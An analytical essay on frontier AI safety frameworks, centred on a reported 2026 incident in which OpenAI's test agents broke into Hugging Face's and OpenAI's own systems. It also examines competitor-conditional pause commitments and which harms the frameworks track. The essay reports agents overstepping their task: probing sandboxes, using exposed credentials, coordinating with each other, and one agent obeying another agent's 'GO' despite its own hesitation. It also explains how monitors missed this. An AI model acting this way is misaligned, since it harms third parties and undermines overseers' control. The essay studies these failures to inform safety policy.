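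Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI, the developer, knew about it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's investigation began with an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

#### What OpenAI was monitoring

OpenAI already had automated monitors reading models' reasoning in many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in the cyber tests. Constantin reported that Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

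The tests also lacked the protections that OpenAI puts around its products, such as classifiers and a system that reviews an agent's actions. OpenAI had left these off to measure the most that the models could do.

OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitoring since July, so the calculation doesn't show that the July version would have alerted staff as early. Axios reported that OpenAI also believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident.

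#### Who was harmed

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios. They obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI found that they had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that in two of those accounts they only read data.

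OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. The company reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The break-in was serious, but it fell far short of the severe harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and encrypted it. It also paused some training, isolated risky work, and required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The most serious alerts now page staff directly, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

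OpenAI also changed what it rewards in training. During one run, agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and some had earned rewards for it. The company now wants to reward agents for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### Danger without a user

No one asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had warned of the general danger in April 2025, when it wrote in the cybersecurity row of its framework that a model able to get round sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But the matching safeguard applied to "large-scale internal deployment", and it isn't obvious that a test counts as deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment fairly broadly, to cover giving a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks,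 but even this definition doesn't clearly include tests.

Dangerous-capability tests are meant to come before the danger, but running them can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's testers remove nearly all of a model's refusals and give it the best available tools. This is fairly safe when the model answers questions about biology, because a person would still have to act on the answers in a laboratory. It is much less safe when the model acts on its own and the test is to break into computers, because testers then have to put the model close to the situation they fear with most of its protections off.

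The test's difficulty probably made matters worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer that wants to find the upper limit of a model's ability has to set some tasks that the model can't do. OpenAI's agents responded to those tasks by trying increasingly risky strategies.

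After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI designed the test after it knew what to look for, so the figure may not hold for other kinds of misbehaviour. Still, the result suggests that the same model can be far more dangerous in its developer's laboratory than when customers use it.

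The problem extended beyond one company and one model. OpenAI had described a separate case the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused a pre-release model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

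Work on internal risk has since moved towards checks at several points in a model's life. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company wants this documentation to become a full safety case, though it admits that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI set out separate protections for three stages: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

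These proposals address the right gap. A check before training continues could have caught the behaviour that OpenAI's agents were learning in May, whereas a check before release would never have taken place, because the company did not plan to release the model. But the proposals depend on staff acting on what the checks find. One team at OpenAI had seen warning signs about six weeks before the breach, and the people who handled the July outage did not know what those signs meant.

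### Why the heaviest misuse checks still belong at release

None of this makes release a bad place to guard against terrorists. Most people who would misuse a model don't work for the company that built it, and release increases the number of people with access enormously. If N people can use a model and a fraction q of them would try to build a weapon with it, then the expected number of attempts is

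N × q

Suppose that one person in ten million would try to misuse a model. A company with 5,000 employees and 100 million public users should then expect 0.0005 attempts from its staff and 10 from the public. Background checks should lower the staff number further.

Strict misuse safeguards would also hinder legitimate work inside a company. Researchers can't measure what a model knows about pathogens if it refuses to discuss them, and they can't study jailbreaks without writing some. It makes sense to give a few trusted people a less restricted model and reserve the strongest filters for public access.

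AI Lab Watch adds that misuse through a company's own service is relatively low-stakes, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone manages it on a large scale, and the company can then withdraw the model. The argument applies well to cyberattacks, which often come in large numbers and vary in size, but less well to biological weapons, where the first successful attack could be a catastrophe.

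The calculation also treats every attempt as equally dangerous, but an employee may have access to a version without refusals, know how the monitoring works, or be able to copy the weights. Google's recommended security for dangerous models can include teams that look for insider threats and rules that stop one person from acting alone. These measures mainly stop staff from stealing or altering a model, and do less to stop an authorised person from using it for harm. This matters most with a model that can automate research, because a handful of people could direct a very large amount of skilled work.

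So the reply holds for ordinary misuse, and Google's decision to apply its misuse safeguards at release is reasonable for biology. The reply doesn't apply to a model that causes harm by itself, because what happens in a test without users doesn't depend on how many people would use the model after release.

### One model or many agents

Most capability thresholds describe what "the model" can do. At OpenAI, though, a group of agents broke into Hugging Face together. Some looked for security flaws, others looked for passwords, and others coordinated the work. OpenAI thinks this let them do far more than any one of them could have done alone.

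A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each agent has a 10% chance of finding a way through any given step. One agent completes all three about once in a thousand attempts. If fifty agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them completes the attack is

1 − (1 − 0.1³)^50 ≈ 5%

If the fifty share their discoveries, each step needs only one agent to solve it, and the chance becomes

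(1 − 0.9^50)³ ≈ 98%

Real groups will gain less than this, because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. OpenAI's agents also interfered with each other, and a few refused to take part. But a developer that tests its agents separately could still badly underestimate what they can do together. Cooperation that the testers didn't allow for increases E in the earlier condition for a safety buffer.

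It can also mislead a developer about how a model will behave. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this went beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as permission. If OpenAI had tested the first agent alone, it might have concluded that the agent knew when to stop. The company is now training its agents to distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them.

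Google recognises that a model's effects depend on what surrounds it. It expects the acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It therefore argues against the most expensive security, since a thief who took only the weights would not get the whole system. This dependence on surroundings also makes testing harder, because some of the surroundings are unplanned. The group of agents that attacked Hugging Face formed because the agents found a way to communicate, without anyone at OpenAI building it.

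### When others hold the weights

Developers can withdraw a model only while they control every copy of it. Some make open-weight releases, which means they publish a model's weights so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. The developer can't get the weights back afterwards. An open-weight release also removes two of the three defences against misuse that OpenAI lists, monitoring and restricted access, and users can remove the third by training the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

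Under OpenAI's framework, releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment. The framework also says that testers should retrain a model if the company plans to release its weights, because an attacker could do the same. This is sensible, since it measures what people could do with the model after removing its protections.

Google allows more room for judgement. It recommends a level of security for each dangerous ability, but may accept a lower level if it decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google would still have to find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, which ought to be harder for a model it can't monitor. The framework doesn't explain how to weigh the benefits against the risks, although Google couldn't undo a mistaken release.

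Open models have benefits for defenders. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to investigate the attack on its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued afterwards that AI safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Defenders who depend on a company's service are subject to its filters, which may block legitimate security work along with attacks.

Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as an open-weight release, but without anyone deciding that the benefits are worth the risk. The threat of theft is the main reason the frameworks require security before release. Google accepts that powerful states might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but it recommends only level 2+ security, arguing that automated defences could reduce the damage and that stronger protection would slow innovation. Its rule for such models therefore assumes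 that society could cope if some of the weights got out.

A developer can also copy many of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anyone with enough access to the service can try this, and the copy may not refuse requests that the original would refuse. Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, though monitoring and limits on use may help. OpenAI's framework covers distilled models that the company makes itself, but the company can't control a copy that someone else has made.

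Even perfect control of one company's weights would protect people only until other developers caught up. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of its agents. Outsiders could then run such agents without OpenAI's protections.

### Release in stages

Companies usually release a model in stages. They may begin with a few testers, then add paying customers, then the general public, and they keep changing the model afterwards. Google may make a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, without first doing its full assessment if it judges that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a Critical level.

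Staged access can make release safer, because a developer can watch how a small group uses a model before offering it to more people. OpenAI did this when it limited Astra's most advanced cyber features. Axios reported that the company acknowledged the limits would also prevent some businesses and public agencies from finding and fixing their own security weaknesses. Early testers are also usually more trustworthy than later users, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how criminals will use the same features.

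Updates can also make a model dangerous in small steps. Google guards against this by comparing a new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, so small gains in capability can add up to enough to trigger another. However, Google requires a new assessment only if it also believes that the gains could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe.

OpenAI applies its framework when it adds major new features, lets users retrain a model, or releases an update that makes a model unexpectedly more capable by a large margin. If a model was below High, a modified version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think it is significantly more capable. This is practical for a company that updates its models constantly, but someone has to suspect a jump in ability before the company looks for one. When it is unclear whether the framework covers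 a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

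## The assumption that rivals will not stop

A company gains little by guarding its own model if a competitor soon releases one that is just as dangerous. All three developers expect their competitors to keep building, and they limit their promises for that reason.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. Google thinks some measures have little social value unless the whole field adopts them. Security is one example, since a thief who can't get Google's weights may be able to steal a competitor's. Anthropic goes furthest, listing what it plans to do regardless of other companies separately from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low.

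All of this depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. But OpenAI first has to confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic allows for careless competitors from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes Anthropic's approach as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

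Marginal risk is a dangerous basis for a decision because every company can appeal to it at once. Suppose five companies sell models that would help a terrorist equally well. Each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the terrorist would switch to another, so all five models stay on sale.

Anthropic has some protection against this, because it must make the argument openly. If it thinks the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its marginal effect on that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and how much the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum, but that minimum would be low if the rival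 were very careless.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's promises always had an exception for competitors. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was much broader, as Williams and Freund point out. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

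Anthropic gave three main reasons for the February 2026 rewrite. Its tests had produced ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and Washington was prioritizing competitiveness and growth. And some of the protections it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In 2023 it had hoped that by the time it needed these protections, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help. It could have made the higher safety levels easy to meet by defining them loosely, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

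Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because it might then have to pause or pay for very expensive protections. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, told readers that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely" and regarded the move away from implied promises to pause as the biggest change.

Anthropic argues for its assumption about rivals in the policy itself, which developers don't do for most of their assumptions. It admits that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore weakened an existing promise partly because of a forecast.

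### The argument and its weak points

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If one developer pauses, the others will go on building.
2. The pause will therefore not lower the total risk, and may raise it.
3. A developer that stays at the frontier can do safety research and influence the rest of the industry, and it would lose much of this by pausing.
4. A developer should therefore make its strictest limits conditional on what others do.

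OpenAI's pauses are evidence both for and against the first premise. They show that a leading developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals. After the two-week pause in August 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, when an agent escaped a training sandbox. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

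Competition probably made the August pause harder for OpenAI. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai, noted that the pause came while investors were disappointed with the company's growth. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion. It seems fair to expect that companies will sometimes stop for a few weeks to fix a particular problem, but much less safe to expect them to stop for the year or more that strong security might take.

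One objection is that a long pause could change what rivals do. Williams and Freund think a long pause by Anthropic would have credibly signalled that it took the risks seriously, and might have prompted wider action. A risk report in which a developer admits to unacceptable danger while defending a release would have much less effect.

The reply is that a pause works as a signal only if it convinces people. Anthropic's old rule could have required a pause once the company could no longer show that the risk was low, which may be years before anyone can show that it is high. Politicians might dismiss such a pause as a false alarm, and less worried competitors would use the time to win customers and staff. This is a good argument against promising to pause on ambiguous evidence, but it is weaker when a company has concrete evidence, as OpenAI did after Astra broke into a widely used browser.

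The second premise is right about some dangers and wrong about others. Users who want to do harm can often switch to another model, but accidents don't work this way. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of losing control of a model in a way that causes a disaster, and that these chances are independent. The total risk is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

If one developer pauses, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%. The Hugging Face breach was an accident of this kind, because no competitor would have caused it if OpenAI had cancelled its test.

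Anthropic could answer that a pause also makes the other developers more dangerous, because they gain the customers and talent that the pausing company loses, and feel less pressure to match its standards. In the example, the benefit of the pause disappears if each remaining developer's risk rises from 2% to 2.5%. That increase is small enough that the argument can't be dismissed. But the argument depends on how rivals respond, and Anthropic has published no estimate of this.

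Anthropic has reasonable evidence for the third premise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way this influence works. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies usually then become more interested in the practice.

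Amodei also concedes that this influence works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. A leader that slowed down would therefore keep some of its influence and take some pressure off everyone else. Influence can also do harm. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that they will use its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new reports. The premise also supports what investors would want anyway, which is a reason to check it especially carefully.

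Even if all three premises are true, they support conditional promises only for safeguards that would put a developer far behind its competitors. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. Neither promise would do that, so fear of competitors doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

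Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic's promise to pause. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option because they would rather a company admit its limits than keep a promise it won't follow. They leave out a fourth, in which the company keeps its promise and an outside body decides when competitors have made it pointless. That would have reduced the temptation to understate risk, although Anthropic points out that no well-established organisations yet exist even for reviewing its risk reports.

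### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. The scores in this table are invented and rate each outcome by a company's own standards, counting both profit and safety.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| A continues | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If A is sure that B will continue, A should continue too, because 3 is better than 1. B reasons the same way about A. Both end up with 3, although each would have preferred to pause if it had trusted the other to pause.

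If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 8p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 7p, to A. Continuing is worth 6p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 3p. Pausing is better if p is more than one half. With these scores, a company that announces it will never stop alone lowers p for everyone else, which can help to cause the race it fears. A believable promise to stop if the others do raises p, which can help to prevent that race.

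Trust is harder to build among many companies. If company A needs five competitors to pause, and each independently has an 85% chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is 44%.

Now suppose that racing ahead alone is worth 10 instead of 6. Continuing is then better by 2 points whatever the other company does, so even complete trust won't lead to a pause. This is the situation known as the prisoner's dilemma. A shared limit can solve it if breaking the limit costs enough. If inspectors catch a violator with probability q, and the penalty is c points, then pausing becomes the better choice for both when

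q × c > 2

With a penalty of 5, inspectors would have to catch violators more than 40% of the time.

Some companies may not want a joint pause. A developer that is behind, or that thinks the danger is exaggerated, might see a leader's pause as an opportunity. If B values a joint pause at only 2 and a race at 3, it will prefer the race and will not sign a voluntary agreement. To keep B from racing ahead while A pauses, a law would need an expected penalty of more than 8 points.

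Anthropic is right that in all these cases a company does worse by pausing alone, but the remedy differs. Companies that would like to stop together mainly need reassurance, those in a prisoner's dilemma need inspections and penalties, and a company that prefers the race needs a law it can't opt out of.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic makes some promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated research.

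| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and is in the lead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Its competitors have strong protections | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
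| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay in the case that worries Anthropic most, where it is roughly level with a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the table, but it does not commit to doing so.

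Uncertainty about rivals also favours continuing. If Anthropic can't tell whether a competitor is close behind, it lacks clear evidence of a lead, so the first promise doesn't apply. The company admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of the scenarios applies. Its 2024 and 2025 policies instead treated uncertainty about a model's abilities as a reason for caution.

Clear evidence about a competitor's unreleased models would be very hard to get. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate the company's pace, and rivals have no such access. OpenAI's public goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would also make it hard for Anthropic to show that nobody else was close, unless "soon" meant a few months.

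Evidence about protections should be somewhat easier to find, since companies publish safety reports and outsiders can test the products by attacking them. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's own reports still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose, and its competitors are also tempted to present themselves well. The third promise is the most practical because Anthropic needs to learn about only one safeguard, and a company that has built a good one has good reason to advertise it.

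Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with much the same access as its employees, could help with all three. Amodei called for them in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If one organisation had evaluators at several companies, it could tell each company whether the others met an agreed standard without revealing their secrets. The companies would have to agree on the standard first, and let the evaluators publish more than METR could about Anthropic.

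### The turn towards shared limits

By September 2026, some leaders of these companies were asking for limits that would also apply to their rivals. At a staff meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Pachocki argued that AI laboratories could not deal with the risks alone, according to Outlook Business. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for national and international standards, common measurements and a shared system for reporting incidents.

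On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the first joint agreement, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could help companies trust one another, but an agreement to press ahead does not limit the pace of development.

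Altman later went over three proposals with his staff that the industry had discussed. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find that slowing the technology down was difficult, and that getting every frontier developer to agree on how to do it was much harder.

#### A common measure

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to exceed them until they understood their models' behaviour much better and had better tools for monitoring them. Developers would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims. As a first step, OpenAI published perplexity scores for its models for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99, while the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for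 industry-wide limits on AI models*.

A common number would make it easier to judge whether a competitor was keeping its word, which is what p depends on in the example. It would work only if companies scored their models on the same text and inspectors could be sure that nobody had trained on it. Pachocki presented the scores as a measure of pretraining, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had picked up much of their worrying behaviour in later reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make a model far more dangerous. The "other measurements" would have to cover this later training, and companies would find those hardest to agree on.

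#### Two proposals on one day

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

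Amodei published his essay the same day and asked for a federal law. It would have five parts:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI;
- rules to control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

He still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he is convinced that developers now need to slow down. Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards these rules. In March, Williams and Freund had criticised the company for doing less to promote regulation than its own argument required, and the essay answers much of that criticism.

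### What the companies have conceded

Both companies now treat their rivals' behaviour as something rules could change, though in their frameworks they mostly treat it as something to adapt to. They have not accepted that a company should pause for long on its own. Their case for shared rules depends on the same fear of falling behind that Anthropic used to justify its rewrite.

Stanciuc reported that Altman and Pachocki have both said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. But OpenAI's framework still allows the company to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release. If Altman and Pachocki meant what they said, OpenAI ought to remove that clause in the planned revision or explain why it should stay.

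Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He therefore thinks that at some level of danger, the behaviour of competitors no longer justifies carrying on. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify that level, and the company would have to recognise it despite having a great deal to lose by stopping.

Constantin notes that the OpenAI proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a consequence for breaking the rules. Both q and c in the two-developer example are therefore unknown. A voluntary agreement might be enough if every leading company would prefer to slow down together, but nobody has shown that they all would.

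A law could supply the inspectors and the penalties. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Republicans in Congress have done little to regulate AI, but Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, could pass a bill, though the White House may resist it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the Anthropic CEO's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside the company.

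Even under a strong federal law, US developers would still have foreign competitors. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. The two governments can use the hotline to warn each other about accidents, but they can't use it to check whether the other's developers have slowed down.

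## The assumption that serious harm is sudden, new and measurable

A developer's tests and safeguards protect people only from dangers the developer has decided to look for. OpenAI's table includes cybersecurity, so early evidence that Astra might be Critical was enough for the company to restrict work on the model. OpenAI said that this evidence, together with the Hugging Face breach, had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. No test result can trigger a similar response to a harm the table leaves out, because the developer has set no threshold for it.

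OpenAI decides what gets a row by applying five criteria, and a risk has to meet all of them:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the AI ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
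4. Net new: nobody could already bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of a fixed base year.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI says it set the severity bar so high because the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size. It gives no reason for the fifth criterion, but a plausible one is that a company has less need to prevent a harm in advance if people can notice it and stop it partway.

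Suppose that bad advice from an AI system contributes to 500 accidents over five years, and each kills ten people. The total of 5,000 deaths is above OpenAI's threshold. But the company could correct the fault after the first few accidents, so the other deaths aren't inevitable and the risk fails the fifth criterion. Excluding the risk is sensible as long as someone notices that the accidents have a common cause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, uses much lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But these apply to a single incident, so none of the 500 accidents would reach them.

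### How Anthropic and Google define the worst harms

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its "plain meaning", without specifying a number of deaths, a sum of money or a speed. The definition is broad enough to include slow harms, since one of Anthropic's examples, the destabilisation of global systems, could happen over decades. The table of thresholds is much narrower. Its closest entry to politics is the row on automated research, where Anthropic worries about "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". But Anthropic promises to explain in each Risk Report how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, so it could add a slow one without rewriting the policy.

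Google considers speed when it decides how much protection a risk needs, while OpenAI uses speed to decide whether to track a risk at all. For manipulation, Google argues that the "lower velocity" of the harm and society's ability to defend itself are reasons against very expensive security. Google's approach seems better, because a slow harm can still get a threshold and a test even if it doesn't justify the strongest security. So far, slowness hasn't lowered the security Google recommends for manipulation, which is the same level it recommends for biological weapons.

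Google also mentions "structural risks", but only as something that automated research could make worse. It has no separate threshold for them.

### Five harms, five criteria

The table applies OpenAI's criteria to five possible harms. Concentration of power here means a small group using AI to take control of a government or an economy without needing the cooperation of the officials, soldiers or workers who could once have refused.

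| Harm | Plausible? | Measurable? | Severe? | Net new? | Instantaneous or irremediable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Yes | Yes, by proxy | Yes | Yes, for novices | Yes |
| Large cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at that scale and cost | Yes |
| Mass persuasion | Yes | Partly | Possibly | Yes, at that cost | Disputed |
| Concentration of power | Yes | Not by testing a model | Only if it leads to deaths or economic damage | Partly | Possibly irremediable |
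| Gradual loss of human influence over institutions | Disputed | Not by testing a model | Yes, if it happens | Yes | Slow, but irremediable if the theory is right |

OpenAI tracks the first two and has decided that persuasion doesn't qualify. Its table has no row for the last two, and the company hasn't explained its judgement on each criterion, so many of these entries are debatable.

Concentration of power most clearly fails the requirement that harm be measurable. A test can show that a model can do an official's job, but not who will give the model its orders. A coup might also end a democracy without killing anyone or damaging the economy, in which case it would not meet OpenAI's severity threshold, which is set in deaths and dollars.

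Gradual loss of influence also fails OpenAI's second criterion, measurability, although parts of it are easy to measure. For over a century, economists have tracked the share of national income that goes to workers, but that figure describes an economy, and the criterion requires a test of a model. Slowness alone wouldn't exclude this harm, because the fifth criterion also covers harms that nobody can remedy.

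Persuasion is hard to test and may be slow, the damage from concentrated power is mostly political, and a loss of influence would come from the way a whole society uses AI. None of these three exclusions depends on judging the harm to be small.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four dangers covered by OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023. OpenAI reasoned that people usually need a lot of effort to create highly persuasive material, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness for almost nothing. A model rated Medium would be as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece. A model rated High would be as persuasive as a person capable of changing a whole country, and could "dramatically affect elections". One rated Critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised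 not to release any model still rated High after safeguards.

The company removed the persuasion category in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for state laws and an industry standard on labelling the origin of AI-made content. It also said that it already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views, and that it investigated influence operations. It said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not specify which one.

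Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that this meant OpenAI would stop testing models for persuasion before release. One AI safety researcher, who asked not to be named, told them the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate in advance and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories.

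Others disagreed. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said that OpenAI was ignoring context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks a lower priority just as AI systems came closer to posing them.

The most detailed criticism came from Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He could find only one technical reason for excluding persuasion, the fifth criterion. He accepted that this criterion has a sensible purpose, but argued that persuasion could be irremediable in practice, because people who have been persuaded won't want to undo it. He also doubted that society could respond to a model at the old Critical level, because the model might convince people that it wasn't dangerous.

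This argument is strong for a Critical model, but nobody has shown that such a model is possible. Ordinary propaganda is easier to remedy, since opponents can answer it and voters can change their minds. Election manipulation falls between the two. A campaign may take months, but the result arrives in one night and can put someone in power for years. If OpenAI wanted to exclude that case, its severity bar would be a better reason than speed.

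OpenAI's point about society doesn't justify the removal either. Biological weapons and cyberattacks also need a response from society, and OpenAI still tracks both. Its Critical row for biology includes a promise to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, alongside the rule about halting development.

Persuasion's failure to meet the criteria also doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped it altogether. The company could have moved persuasion to its separate research list, as it did with nuclear weapons, but as Mowshowitz pointed out, OpenAI put it on neither list.

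Five months later, Google did the opposite. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory. It told reporters that it had developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Such tests are slow and can't safely reproduce a real manipulation campaign, but biology tests have similar limits.

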